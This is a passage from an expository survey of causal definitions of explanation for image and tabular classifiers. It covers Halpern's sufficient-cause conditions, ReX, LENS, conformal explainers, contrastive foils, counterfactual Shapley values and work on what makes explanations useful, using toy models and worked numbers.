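| Context | Matches it takes to burn the forest | Arsonists who drop a match |
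|---|---|---|
| u1 | 1 | 1 and 2 |
| u2 | 1 | 1, 2 and 3 |
| u3 | 2 | 1 and 3 |
| u4 (added) | 2 | None |

A set of facts is a sufficient cause of the outcome in a context if:

- the facts and the outcome hold there (truth)
- at least one of the facts belongs to an actual cause, possibly together with facts outside the set (dependence)
- an intervention that makes the facts true brings about the outcome in every context (sufficiency)
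- no smaller part of the set meets all these conditions (minimality).

Chockler and Halpern claim that the matches of arsonists 1 and 2 together are a sufficient cause of the fire in u1 and u2. They don't check minimality, and the claim fails with only their three contexts because arsonist 1's match is enough by itself in all of them. In u3, for example, arsonist 3 drops the other match. The claim holds if u4 is included, because nobody else drops a match there, so it takes both matches to guarantee the fire.

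The four contexts show what each condition excludes. Truth rules out this pair in u3, where arsonist 2 dropped nothing. Sufficiency rules out arsonist 1's match alone, because it wouldn't burn the forest in u4. Minimality rules out all three matches together, because the pair guarantees the fire without the third.

The dependence condition is harder to motivate. In u1, the forest would have been saved only if both arsonists had held back, so the pair is the actual cause. In u2, all three would have had to hold back, so the pair is only part of an actual cause. This is why the condition lets us add facts from outside the set to complete the cause.

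An example adapted from another of Chockler and Halpern's shows why a sufficient cause needs the dependence condition. Suppose that one match is enough to burn the forest and that arsonist 1 drops a match exactly when arsonist 2 does. Making arsonist 1 drop a match guarantees a fire, and no smaller set does. But if only arsonist 1 had held back, arsonist 2's match would still have burned the forest, whereas if arsonist 2 had held back, neither would have dropped a match. Arsonist 2's match is therefore the actual cause by itself, and the dependence condition correctly excludes arsonist 1's.

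### From sufficient cause to explanation

Halpern defines an explanation relative to a stated set of contexts, such as those the person asking still considers possible. The facts in the explanation must guarantee the outcome in every context in the set. In each context where the facts and the outcome both hold, at least one of the facts must be part of an actual cause of the outcome. No smaller set of facts may meet both conditions. The facts and the outcome must also hold together in at least one of the contexts.

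Whether something counts as an explanation can therefore depend on what somebody knows. An investigator who considers all four contexts possible can explain the fire by the matches of arsonists 1 and 2. If she knows that one match was enough, only u1 and u2 remain, and arsonist 1's match explains the fire by itself. If she knows instead that arsonist 2 dropped nothing, only u3 and u4 remain, and the two matches together are no longer a possible explanation.

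Halpern and Pearl published an earlier definition in 2005. As Chockler and Halpern describe it, that definition used a different account of actual causes and required some part of the explanation to be an actual cause on its own. It did not require the facts to bring about the outcome across the contexts.

### The two example models

We apply these definitions to the either-input model f = min(1, x1 + x2) and the both-inputs model g = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1). Each input is 0 or 1, so there are four contexts. The outcome to explain is each model's output of 1 at (1,1).

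Joint erasure showed that the output of f falls only if both inputs change to 0, so the two inputs together are the actual cause. But x1 = 1 guarantees an output of 1 whatever x2 is, and x2 = 1 guarantees it whatever x1 is, so each input is an explanation by itself.

In g, changing either input to 0 lowers the output to 0, so each input is an actual cause. Neither input alone guarantees the output, so the pair is the only explanation.

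| | Either-input model f | Both-inputs model g |
|---|---|---|
| Actual causes | {x1, x2} | {x1} and {x2} |
| Explanations | {x1} and {x2} | {x1, x2} |

The definitions distinguish the two models. Integrated gradients and Shapley values could not, because both methods gave each model scores of (0.5, 0.5). The definitions also show why "the cause of the output" is ambiguous. Preventing the output of f requires changing both inputs, but only one of them is needed to guarantee it.

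The models' roles reverse when the outcome is an output of 0 at (0,0). Then x1 = 0 is enough to explain the output of g, but explaining the output of f requires both x1 = 0 and x2 = 0.

An explanation also needs a precisely stated outcome. Suppose the inputs can be 0.6 as well, and f outputs 1 at (0.6, 0.6). Neither input alone guarantees an output of exactly 1, because f would be 0.6 if the other were 0, so the pair is the explanation. If the outcome is "an output of at least 0.5", either input alone explains it.

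### Applying the definition to images

Checking for actual causes can be laborious. Chockler and Halpern prove that the check is unnecessary for some classifiers, where an explanation only has to be sufficient and minimal. This holds when changing some inputs never changes the others, every combination of input values occurs in some context, the output depends directly only on the inputs, and at least one combination gives a different output.

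If a set of pixels guarantees the output, any smallest change to the image that alters the output must change at least one pixel in the set, because otherwise the set would still guarantee the original output. The set therefore contains at least one pixel that is part of an actual cause.

This result depends on letting facts from outside the explanation complete the actual cause. In 2021, Mothilal and colleagues used a version of Halpern's definition that required some part of the explanation to be an actual cause by itself in every context. Chockler and Halpern test this version on an election with the same structure as f, in which any one of three votes is enough for the candidate to win. When all three voters choose the candidate, only the three votes together are an actual cause, so the only explanation under the 2021 version is that all three voted that way. Similarly, if any one of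 three pairs of a cat's parts (ears and nose, tail and hind paws, or front paws and fur) would be enough for the label "cat", the only explanation under the 2021 version is all six parts together.

Few sets of pixels guarantee an output, so Halpern also defines partial explanations, whose goodness is measured by two probabilities. α is the probability that the dependence condition holds, given the facts and the outcome. β is the probability that making the facts true produces the outcome. In g, x1 = 1 has α = 1, and β equals the probability that x2 is 1. If x1 stands for ears and x2 for whiskers, and 95 per cent of the pictures show whiskers, then β for the ears is 0.95. If a β of 0.9 is good enough, the ears alone count as an explanation in both f and g. The explanation then doesn't distinguish the two models, because the data contain few cases that would show how they differ.

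### Explaining "no tumour"

A program that reads scans may also have to explain why it found no tumour. Chockler and Halpern argue that the same definition applies. The explanation must consist of pixel values that make the answer "no tumour" very probable, and some change involving at least some of those pixels must turn the answer into "tumour".

A simple detector that checks two sites and outputs "tumour" if either looks suspicious behaves like f. One suspicious site is enough to explain "tumour", but an explanation of "no tumour" must include both sites, just as an explanation of f = 0 must include both zeros. A real tumour can appear almost anywhere in the brain, so an explanation of "no tumour" may have to cover many places. Chockler and Halpern noted in 2024 that none of the existing tools for image classifiers could explain an absence. These tools begin by ranking pixels, and when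 nothing is there, no pixel obviously deserves a higher rank than the others.

Another problem is that a single meaningless pixel can pass as an explanation when tumours are rare. If one scan in a hundred shows a tumour, a pixel that carries almost no information still has a β of about 0.99, because nearly every scan gets the answer "no tumour" anyway. Its α can be high too, because changing that pixel along with others might produce "tumour".

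Chockler and Halpern propose calculating the probabilities only for patients whose doctors suspect a tumour, and requiring α and β to be very close to 1. If 30 per cent of those patients have a tumour, the meaningless pixel's β falls to about 0.7. An acceptable explanation would then have to include pixels from all the likely sites. One could also restrict the contexts to scans in which everything outside the most suspicious regions is blank, much as a radiologist might discuss only those regions with a colleague. Another option is a net of healthy-looking pixels, spaced so closely that even the smallest tumour couldn't fit between them. Chockler and Halpern did not test these proposals on real scans.

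### ReX: a search for sufficient pixels

In *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026) present ReX, a program that searches for small sufficient sets of pixels. They define an explanation as a set of pixels that preserves the original class when a fixed value masks all the others, and that has no smaller subset that does the same.

ReX's definition is weaker than Halpern's condition because it tests sufficiency in only one context, the fully masked picture. For f and g, with 0 as the masking value, the explanations are the same as before. They differ in the earlier linear example, where three factors contribute 3, 2 and −4 and a sum above zero means "yes". By ReX's definition, the 3 and the 2 are each an explanation, since either gives "yes" when the other two factors are masked. But if we uncover the −4 next to just one of them, the answer becomes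 "no". Only the 3 and the 2 together preserve "yes" whether or not the −4 is visible.

Chockler and colleagues chose a single context because they expect less intuitive results if the other pixels can take any value, as they can in the earlier method Anchors. Their objection doesn't apply to this example because it only hides or shows the input's own values.

They rank pixels by responsibility. A pixel's responsibility is 1/k, where k is the size of the smallest explanation that contains it, or 0 if no explanation does. Both inputs of f have a responsibility of 1 and both inputs of g have 0.5, so these scores distinguish the models. (The formula printed in the algorithm counts masked regions instead, and would give 0.5 for f and 1 for g. The paper's worked examples follow the definition.)

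Calculating responsibility exactly would take far too long for a photograph, so ReX approximates it:

1. Divide the picture at random into four rectangles. Run the classifier with every combination of them visible and the rest masked, which takes 14 runs in addition to the one on the whole picture.
2. Give each rectangle a responsibility that depends on how many others it needs to preserve the class.
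3. Take the smallest combination that preserves the class and divide each of its rectangles into four again, while keeping the others in the combination visible. Continue until a rectangle has fewer than 10 pixels or its four parts all have the same responsibility.
4. Repeat the process from 20 random starting divisions. Spread each rectangle's responsibility evenly over its pixels and combine the results into one ranking.
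5. Start from a fully masked picture and uncover the pixels in order of rank until the original class returns.

The final set is sufficient in the masked picture, because the program has just run the classifier on it. The set may not be minimal, because the program doesn't check afterwards whether it could remove any pixels.

In one example, the network ResNet50 recognises a bus with a person standing in front of its middle. ReX found that the area around the rear tyre was enough for the network to classify the image as a bus. ReX found a second explanation around the front tyre, but it also needed a small piece of the rear tyre.

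Chockler and colleagues compared ReX with other methods on three networks. They applied step 5 to every method's map and measured how much of the picture it had to uncover. Among the competitors, LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the picture, RISE averages the outputs over randomly masked copies, and KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values. The table gives the average percentage of the picture uncovered for ImageNet photographs:

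| Method | ResNet50 | ConvNext | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3 | 2.9 | 16.9 |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9 | 3.4 | 62.8 |
| LIME | 6.5 | 4.9 | 22.5 |
| RISE | 10.3 | 6.2 | 33.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 40.6 | 34.1 | 47.1 |
| KernelSHAP | 66.9 | 43.6 | 54.8 |

ReX needed the fewest pixels on all three networks. The paper's summary gives an average of 3 to 5 per cent of the picture, but that figure excludes ViT, a transformer for images, where the averages over four datasets ranged from 14 to 22 per cent. On ViT, LIME also had a higher insertion average than ReX for ImageNet photographs (0.73 against 0.69). The size comparison favours ReX because ReX ranks pixels by whether they preserve the class under masking, while the other methods were designed for different purposes.

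Another test used photographs with an added patch that didn't change the classification, so a good explanation should avoid the patch. On ResNet50, 97 per cent of the pixels in ReX's explanations lay outside the patch, compared with 92 per cent for KernelSHAP and 85 per cent for Grad-CAM. KernelSHAP's insertion and deletion averages were almost equal, as they would be for a random ranking, so chance would probably give about 92 per cent, which is lower than ReX's score but higher than Grad-CAM's.

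ReX took about 6 seconds per image on a data-centre GPU, including the final search for pixels. Grad-CAM took about 4 seconds, nearly all of it on the same search, because it produces its map almost instantly.

### Degrees of sufficiency and necessity

For data with fewer inputs than a photograph, it can be feasible to examine every set. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, measure how sufficient and how necessary a factor c is for an output y across a chosen distribution of inputs:

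sufficiency = P(output is y | c holds),

necessity = P(c holds | output is y).

If the four possible inputs to f and g are equally likely, the values for an output of 1 are:

| Factor | Sufficiency in f | Necessity in f | Sufficiency in g | Necessity in g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 = 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both inputs are 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |
| At least one input is 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 1 |

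The models differ again. Necessity in this sense is the fraction of cases with a given output in which a factor holds, which is different from Halpern's dependence. In f, x1 = 1 has a necessity of 0.67 because it holds in two of the three cases with an output of 1. We can't tell from this number whether removing x1 would change the output at (1,1).

Their program, LENS, takes into account the user's preferences, such as for fewer conditions or for changes that are easier to make. It goes through the factors in order of preference, estimates the sufficiency of each from samples, and keeps those that reach a chosen threshold, unless it has already found a preferable one. It then reports how necessary the selected factors are as a group. A low value means the output can also come about in other ways.

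Watson and colleagues compared LENS with Anchors on 100 cases from data about credit applicants, with the threshold set at 0.9. Anchors' rules fell short of the threshold in 14 cases, while LENS met it in all 100. The sets LENS chose were also more sufficient than sets of the same size made from SHAP's top-ranked inputs. This is expected, because LENS searches for sufficient sets directly, while SHAP averages each input's effect over all sets.

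### Sufficient sets with a statistical guarantee

Alkhatib and Lowry (2025), in *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers*, start from an existing saliency map and ask how many of its highlighted pixels one must keep. They use conformal prediction, which sets error rates from past cases. For each image in a calibration set, they find the highest threshold at which keeping only the pixels that score above it, and setting the rest to a fixed baseline, still gives the original class. To get 95 per cent confidence, for example, they choose one threshold low enough for about 95 per cent of the calibration images and apply it to new images.

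The method works with any attribution map, and the five tested include Simonyan and colleagues' gradient saliency. The guarantee still holds when a map ranks pixels badly, but the map then needs a lower threshold and so produces larger sets. FastSHAP, a fast way of estimating Shapley values, generally gave the smallest sets across six datasets, and KernelSHAP gave much larger ones.

According to the abstract, the remaining pixels are guaranteed to be sufficient regardless of what the excluded pixels contain. But the method fixes the excluded pixels at the baseline, so it tests only one context, as ReX does. The guarantee also assumes that new images come from the same source as the calibration images, and it holds on average across images, not for each one.

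Lowering the threshold can also undo a classification. Suppose a model outputs "yes" when a sum is above zero, and a map ranks three inputs that contribute 5, −6 and 2 in that order. The top input alone gives "yes", the top two give "no", and all three give "yes". A threshold low enough to include a sufficient set can therefore also include a pixel that changes the class. This may be one reason Alkhatib and Lowry found that versions of their method that select single pixels matched the chosen confidence level less closely than versions that select whole regions.

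### Difficulties and the authors' replies

Checking that a set of pixels is sufficient takes one run of the classifier, but checking that it is minimal can take a huge number of runs, because any smaller set inside it might also be sufficient. If uncovering more of the picture could never undo a classification, as in f and g, it would be enough to try removing the regions one at a time, but this isn't guaranteed for neural networks. Chockler and colleagues prove that deciding whether a set meets their definition is co-NP-complete, so there is almost certainly no fast method that always works. They say that an approximation is good enough in practice, and that the number of runs ReX needs grows at most in proportion to the number of pixels.

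Watson and colleagues concede that applying LENS to images takes a lot of preparation, but they consider this an advantage. They argue that long lists of contributing factors don't help people, so one should first describe the data in a few meaningful parts. For spam emails, they used parts such as the sender, the subject line and the first sentence instead of the thousands of numbers in word vectors.

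Someone also has to choose what replaces the hidden inputs. When Watson and colleagues studied a classifier that had wrongly labelled the text "read book forget movie" as positive, they used "plate" as the replacement because the classifier treated the usual placeholder for an unknown word as positive. "Read", "forget" and "movie" together were then sufficient for the positive label, and replacing any one of them made the label negative. ReX has a similar weakness. If a network gives the fully masked picture the same class as the original, the explanation by ReX's definition is the empty set.

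Chockler and colleagues defend masking by arguing that covering part of a photograph doesn't change the remaining pixels, and that a partly covered photograph is still a valid photograph. This addresses the concern that pixels might influence one another, but not Hooker and colleagues' concern about pictures unlike the training data. When a network gives its original classification again with only 3 per cent of the pixels visible, the result may partly reflect how the network responds to the mask.

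A minimal set may also mean nothing to a person. ReX's explanation for a photograph of a ladybug covers less than 1 per cent of the picture. Chockler and colleagues reply that a good explanation should reveal the information a model uses "even if that information is not intuitive to a human". This is a fair reply when the aim is to find faults. Carter and colleagues' classifiers, for example, were confident about fragments that people couldn't recognise. But an unintuitive explanation is less helpful to a patient or a loan applicant. Alkhatib and Lowry compromise by selecting whole regions of similar pixels, which are easier to look at.

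One output can have many explanations. ReX found four separate ones in a photograph of a starfish, each sufficient for the label. Chockler and colleagues argue that methods that give only one explanation discard this information about the picture. They also use it to defend ReX's unimpressive deletion scores, since the classifier keeps the label until the deletions have damaged all four areas. This is also why f had a poor deletion average earlier. Halpern's conditions don't rank the four explanations. Choosing the smallest set is one option, but it doesn't help with f, where {x1} and {x2} are the same size.

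## Choosing among the causes: contrast, normality, simplicity and the audience

Halpern's conditions can leave several explanations of one output, so we need another way to choose which to give. The philosopher David Lewis describes the general problem in *Causal Explanation* (1986). He argues that explaining an event means providing some information about its causal history, which is enormous. The causes of a car crash might include an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver, a blind corner and an oncoming car. Each of these has causes too, and the history also includes the availability of petrol and the birth of the driver's grandmother. When one person blames the tyre and another the drink, Lewis thinks they may agree about the history and disagree only about which part matters for their purposes.

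A classifier's output has a long causal history, which runs from the pixels and the network's weights back to the training photographs, the weather when they were taken and the people who labelled them. A saliency map covers only the last step, from input to output, but it still has 50,176 entries for an image 224 pixels square.

Lewis counts even "just coincidence" as explanatory information, because it rules out a plot. By that standard, the blank saliency map of the either-input model f = min(1, x1 + x2) at (1,1) also counts. It shows that no slight change to the inputs would have altered the output, though that is not what most people want to know.

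He lists seven ways to explain badly: saying something false, saying too little, being right by luck, repeating what the listener knows, answering a question she didn't ask, giving her more than she can absorb, and leaving her earlier mistakes uncorrected. The same list applies to telling someone about Melbourne's trains and trams, so he sees nothing special about explaining in this respect. But a program that must choose five pixels or three words needs a more definite rule than "whatever matters to the listener".

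### Why this rather than that

One way to narrow the causal history is to ask why one thing happened rather than an alternative, called the foil. Lewis asks why he visited Melbourne in 1979 rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington. His liking for good philosophy and plenty of trains helped cause the visit, but it would also have helped cause a visit to any of the others. The invitation from Monash University answers the question because it would not have been part of the history of those other visits.

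In 1990, Peter Lipton proposed the stricter condition that the explanation must cite a cause of what happened that has no counterpart in the actual history of the foil. If Oxford had also invited Lewis, the Monash invitation would not explain why he preferred Melbourne to Oxford, even though the Monash invitation still wouldn't have been part of the history of a trip to Oxford.

Tim Miller's survey of the social sciences, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), made foils a standard topic in research on explaining AI systems. It concludes that people ask for explanations relative to a foil, often an unstated one, and rarely expect a complete list of causes. *Explainable AI* (2017) reports that Lipton also saw a practical advantage in this, because someone who only has to explain a difference can give a complete answer without knowing all the causes.

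For a classifier, the foil can change which input matters most. Suppose the cat score is 3·fur + ears, the dog score is 3·fur and the car score is always 0, and the picture has both fur and pointed ears. The gradient of the cat score is 3 for fur and 1 for ears. Subtracting the gradient of the car score changes nothing, so fur is the main reason the answer was "cat" rather than "car". Subtracting the gradient of the dog score leaves 0 for fur and 1 for ears, so only the ears explain why the answer was "cat" rather than "dog". Yin and Neubig's contrastive gradients for language models use the same subtraction.

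Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, adds foils, the alternatives that an outcome is contrasted with, to structural causal models. He distinguishes "Why was this picture labeled 'cat' rather than 'dog'?" from "Why was this picture labeled 'cat' when another was labeled 'dog'?" The second question compares two actual cases, so its answer must cite a difference between the pictures.

Some philosophers think foils add little. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports that David-Hillel Ruben doubts causal explanations are always contrastive, and thinks traditional theories can already handle contrast even if they are. Lewis similarly treats a foil as one way for the person asking to indicate which information she wants. The classifier example supports this view, because once we know the foil, we can get the answer by ordinary subtraction.

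It is harder to know which foil the person has in mind. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) argues for using the answer she would probably have given on her own, so that the explanation addresses the gap in her reasoning. It also notes that with only two classes, contrastive explanations become hard to distinguish from those that look for a small input change that would alter the outcome. A foil can't help us choose between x1 and x2 in f, because the two inputs have identical roles and the only alternative to an output of 1 is a lower output.

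### Causes that reliably make a difference

On James Woodward's account, a factor belongs in an explanation if an intervention on it would have changed the outcome. This test excludes irrelevant facts but usually leaves many candidates. For example, a forest fire started by lightning would not have happened if either the lightning or the oxygen had been absent.

Woodward therefore also values stability. A causal relation is more stable if it still holds when the surrounding circumstances change. Lightning on dry wood starts a fire wherever there is oxygen, which is almost everywhere, whereas adding oxygen starts a fire only if something ignites the wood.

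Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, describe a "manipulation game" that puts numbers on a similar idea. A player picks one factor to change and scores a point in each case where changing it would change the outcome, with each case weighted by its probability. Suppose x1 is 1 in 1 per cent of cases and x2 in 99 per cent, independently. The expected scores for f and for the both-inputs model g = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) are:

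| Factor the player changes | Both-inputs model g | Either-input model f |
|---|---|---|
| x1, usually 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| x2, usually 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Changing x1 changes the output of g whenever x2 is 1, but it changes the output of f only when x2 is 0. If lightning and oxygen are the inputs to g, lightning is by far the better cause to cite.

These scores depend on the range of cases considered. In a store that keeps its air low in oxygen to prevent fires, the ranking could reverse. Who is asking also matters little in Woodward's account. Harding and colleagues object that, on his view, the conversation no longer affects how good an explanation is once the foil is settled.

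### Normal and abnormal causes

People explaining a fire usually name the lightning and leave out the oxygen. In 1986, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller explained such preferences by how easily we can imagine an event going differently. Lee and colleagues quote their claim that a cause "must be an event that could easily have been otherwise".

Christopher Hitchcock and Joshua Knobe argued in 2009 that breaking a rule can also make a cause stand out. In a story they discuss, a receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take them and professors are not, but both regularly do. One day a professor and an assistant each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left when she needs one. Most people who read the story said the professor caused the problem. Both actions were common and necessary for the problem to occur, so frequency can't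 explain this preference. Hitchcock and Knobe suggest that singling out abnormal causes helps us find good places to intervene. A competing interpretation is that people were judging blame rather than causation.

The preference for unusual causes also depends on how the causes combine. Icard, Kominsky and Knobe reported in 2017 that people favour the abnormal cause when both causes are necessary, as in g, but tend to favour the normal one when either is enough, as in f. The table above has the same pattern, which gives some support to the idea that people choose causes by their usefulness, since always naming the rarest cause would give the wrong answer for f.

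### Counterfactual Shapley values

Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions*, build normality into a feature attribution method. They start from Lewis's idea of causal history and ask how the outcome would have changed if a set of factors Z had taken the values it has in another case, drawn at random from the population. The average change is the natural total effect:

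NTE(Z) = actual outcome − average outcome after replacing the values of Z.

Like the ordinary Shapley value, their score for a factor averages what it adds over all orders in which one can change the factors:

φ(X) = average over orders of [NTE(factors before X, and X) − NTE(factors before X)].

Lee and colleagues give the lightning and oxygen case as an example, leaving the probability of lightning as a small number ε. It has the same structure as g. With lightning present in 1 per cent of cases and oxygen in 99 per cent, independently, the calculation is:

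1. Replacing the lightning value prevents the fire in 99 per cent of draws, so NTE(lightning) = 0.99.
2. Replacing the oxygen value prevents it in 1 per cent, so NTE(oxygen) = 0.01.
3. After replacing both, the fire still happens only if both are present, so NTE(both) = 1 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.9901.
4. Lightning adds 0.99 if it comes first and 0.9901 − 0.01 = 0.9801 if it comes second. The average is 0.985.
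5. Oxygen adds 0.01 if it comes first and 0.0001 if it comes second. The average is 0.005.

The values match the usual preference for lightning. With a fixed baseline of (0,0), the ordinary Shapley value gives each factor 0.5. The improvement comes entirely from drawing the baseline from the population. When the factors are a model's own inputs and don't influence one another, the counterfactual value is the ordinary Shapley value averaged over baselines drawn this way. The two values can differ when one factor affects another or when the factors don't fully determine the outcome.

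For f at (1,1) with the same probabilities, each input gets 0.00495, which is half the probability that both inputs would have been 0. So the method gives the rare and the common input equal credit, whereas people tend to prefer the common one.

**What they prove.** Lee and colleagues define three properties and prove that their values have them, the second in a weak form:

- **Causal admissibility:** a factor gets zero if changing it could not have changed the outcome in any case consistent with what we observed.
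- **Explanatory power:** a factor gets a non-zero score whenever some admissible method would give it one.
- **Normality:** if a factor has the same effects in two models but is a more abnormal cause of the outcome in one of them, it gets a higher score there.

They illustrate admissibility with a flu vaccine that never causes flu and often prevents it. In their example, 91 per cent of people would catch flu without the vaccine and 1 per cent with it. Alice had the vaccine and still caught flu. A Shapley value based on average effects assigns her vaccination −0.81, because vaccination greatly reduces flu in the population. The counterfactual value is zero, because Alice would have caught flu either way.

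Explanatory power is weak because effects can cancel. For example, a factor might lower the outcome by 1 directly but raise it by 2 through a second factor. Its effect is +1 overall but −1 with the second factor held fixed, so its counterfactual value is zero. Lee and colleagues show that such exact cancellations are negligibly rare among possible models and that reporting the variance along with the average reveals them.

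In their comparison, integrated gradients is admissible but lacks the other two properties, while explanations based on actual causes lack only normality. Their method is the only one listed with all three. They also chose the properties, so this result is persuasive only to readers who already accept those properties.

Lee and colleagues coloured handwritten digits so that hue was strongly correlated with the digit, except that zeros were white. They trained one classifier on the coloured digits and another on greyscale versions. Shapley values based on associations in the data were identical for the two classifiers, although only one had access to colour. Values based on average interventions differed between the classifiers, but were still nonzero for hue when the colour classifier was given a white zero. For white zeros, the ranges computed for the counterfactual values of hue always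 included a value of 0.

Lee and colleagues also built a causal model of face photographs. In 90 per cent of cases, the mouth is open if the person smiles and closed if they don't. In another 5 per cent the mouth is closed regardless of the smile, and in the remaining 5 per cent it is open regardless. Someone who smiles with a closed mouth must therefore belong to the always-closed group, so the smile had no effect on the mouth. They trained one classifier to detect open mouths on ordinary data, and another on data reweighted to break the link with smiling. For a photograph of a smiling man with his mouth closed, only the counterfactual value correctly gave the smile a score near zero for the reweighted classifier. In tests with 20 photographs from each combination of smile and mouth, the counterfactual values also distinguished the two classifiers where they were expected to differ.

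Lee and colleagues wrote the causal equations themselves, so they knew what the right answers should be. They say the values match human intuition, meaning their own expectations, which they present through two fictional engineers called Alice and Bob. They didn't ask any participants to judge the explanations.

They also prove that for binary variables, observational data alone give no information about these values. In one of their examples, whether a trader gains or loses depends on both the price movement and his choice to buy the stock or bet against it. In another, his choice doesn't affect the outcome. If the price is equally likely to rise or fall, the data look the same in both cases, even in experiments that assign his choice at random. Lee and colleagues therefore compute the range of values compatible with the data and an assumed causal diagram. This limit applies to causes in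 the world, not to a network's dependence on its own inputs.

A factor can be important to the person asking because it is almost always present. Suppose a classifier reports pneumonia only if a scan has both a shadow on the lung and a hospital's mark in the corner. If 1 per cent of scans have the shadow and 99 per cent have the mark, the method gives the mark a value of 0.005, the same as oxygen. But an engineer most needs to know about the mark, because the classifier will miss every case at hospitals that don't use it. If we draw the comparison cases from those hospitals, the mark's value rises to 0.505 and the shadow's falls to 0.495. The method can therefore give the engineer a useful answer, but only if she already suspects that the choice of comparison cases matters.

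### Simplicity against accuracy

The psychologist Tania Lombrozo tested how much people value simplicity in experiments published in 2007. Participants learned about an alien with two symptoms. One disease would cause both symptoms, while two other diseases would each cause one. Given no other information, people preferred the simpler explanation, the single disease.

Simplicity and probability can conflict in this design. If 1 per cent of aliens have the single disease and 20 per cent have each of the others, independently, then 4 per cent have both of the others. An alien with both symptoms is therefore four times as likely to have the two diseases as the single one. Lombrozo found that people needed disproportionately strong probabilistic evidence before they preferred the two-disease explanation. People who chose the simple explanation when it was unlikely also tended to overestimate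 how common the single disease was.

So people can find a simple explanation convincing for reasons unrelated to its truth. The same applies to explanations of models. For example, the partial explanation of g cites only the ears because nearly every picture also shows whiskers. It is shorter than the full explanation but omits that g always needs both features.

Halpern's definition requires minimality. Harding and colleagues object with a case that has the structure of f. Bob finds his milk gone and wants to talk to whoever took it. Both of his roommates drank some, though either alone would have been enough to deplete it. Naming both roommates is clearly the better answer, but minimality allows only one. Harding and colleagues instead give every message a penalty, which can reflect its length and complexity. A helpful speaker then adds a second cause when its benefit to the listener exceeds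 the added penalty. The trade-off can therefore vary, but someone still has to set the penalty.

Lee and colleagues avoid the trade-off by calling an explanation parsimonious if it gives a fixed number of scores per factor. A map with 50,176 pixel scores meets this definition, although that is too many scores for anyone to read as a list.

### What the listener already knows

Denis Hilton argued in 1990 that explanations follow the ordinary rules of conversation. A speaker should be truthful and relevant, and tell listeners what they need without repeating what they already know. Halpern and Pearl's 2005 definition of explanation formalizes part of this. It represents a listener's knowledge as the set of situations she considers possible, and requires an explanation to be something she didn't already know to be true.

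Harding and colleagues think such requirements are too strict. In one of their examples, a thatched house burns down during a drought. Bob knows about both the thatch and the drought but doesn't know which of them causes fires. "Because the roof was thatched" is a good answer if the thatch was the cause. Bob already knew what the roof was made of, but he learns the causal connection from the answer.

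They also object to the requirement that the cited fact be a cause in every possible situation where it holds. Suppose Alice explains her tan by saying she was in Rome, and Bob infers that it was sunny there. On Halpern and Pearl's definition, as Harding and colleagues restate it, this isn't a full explanation, because Bob can imagine that it rained in Rome and Alice used a tanning salon. But an explanation often has to rule out such possibilities.

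Their own account keeps two conditions: the event happened, and the explanation names an actual cause of it. They measure how good it is by its use to the listener:

goodness = his expected reward after hearing it − his expected reward without it.

In a variant of the fire example, Bob has a thatched roof and must decide whether to replace it. Suppose that thatch and drought were both needed for the fire. Bob considers four possibilities equally likely: that fires need thatch, need drought, need both, or need either. The explanations "because of the thatch" and "because of the drought" each rule out one possibility, so they are equally informative, but they aren't equally useful to him. If Bob chooses somewhat imperfectly (with the model's rationality parameter set to 1), his chance of replacing the roof is 62 per cent before he hears either explanation. If he takes what he hears literally,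 the thatch explanation raises that chance to 73 per cent, while the drought explanation lowers it to 58 per cent.

The example also exposes a weakness in the measure. With Harding and colleagues' payoffs, a listener who always chose the best option would replace the roof in all three cases, so neither message would have any value by the formula, even though Bob would have learned something about fires. Their manipulation game partly addresses this by standing in for decisions Bob may face later. The approach also requires the speaker to know the listener's goals, and the designer of an explanation tool often doesn't know them.

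A general version of Lee and colleagues' method also accounts for what the listener knows, by using only comparison cases consistent with that knowledge. If she already knows that lightning struck, lightning gets zero and oxygen gets 0.01, so the ranking reverses. Bob and his thatched roof are a counterexample to this rule too, because it gives a known fact no credit even when the listener doesn't know that it was the cause.

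### How gradient saliency does by these criteria

The gradient of the cat score does not depend on the foil, the alternative that the user has in mind. In the fur and ears example, it ranks fur first whether the user asks "why not a dog?" or "why not a car?". A user who knows which alternative interests her can instead take the gradient of the difference between the two classes' scores. The gradient of the cat probability compares cat with all the other classes at once, weighted by their probabilities.

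The gradient measures difference-making, but only for tiny changes, and it doesn't show how stable that difference-making is. In both models, a gradient of (1,1) is the same whether the input is one step from a kink or far from one. In Feng and colleagues' tests on text, deleting a single word could overturn the ranking.

Gradient saliency does not take normality into account, because it is computed only from the network and one input. In g, lightning and oxygen both have a gradient of 1, however rare lightning is. This helps the engineer looking for a hospital's mark, because the mark scores as high as the shadow on the lung, whereas a map that favoured rare causes would have hidden it.

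Gradient saliency also doesn't limit the length of an explanation. Viewers can take in thousands of scores at once from a picture, which helps with Lewis's worry about giving people more than they can absorb. But they then have to decide which bright patch matters and what to call it, so two people can agree on the map and disagree about whether the network used the ears or the edge of the head. A threshold reduces the number of highlighted pixels, but the gradient gives no reason to keep 5 per cent of the pixels rather than 10.

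A radiologist, a patient and an engineer who ask about the same scan get the same saliency map, and it often shows them only what they already assumed. A bright patch on a cat's face adds little for someone who expected the network to use that region, but a bright patch on the sky in the tank photographs would correct a mistaken assumption. Both maps come from the same calculation, so their value depends on what the viewer believed beforehand.

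### Do saliency maps help people?

If an explanation should be useful to the listener, experiments with people test it more directly than comparisons between maps do. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked participants to predict how an image classifier would label new pictures. Maps made with layer-wise relevance propagation helped participants notice some features the network responded to, but gave very limited help in predicting its labels.

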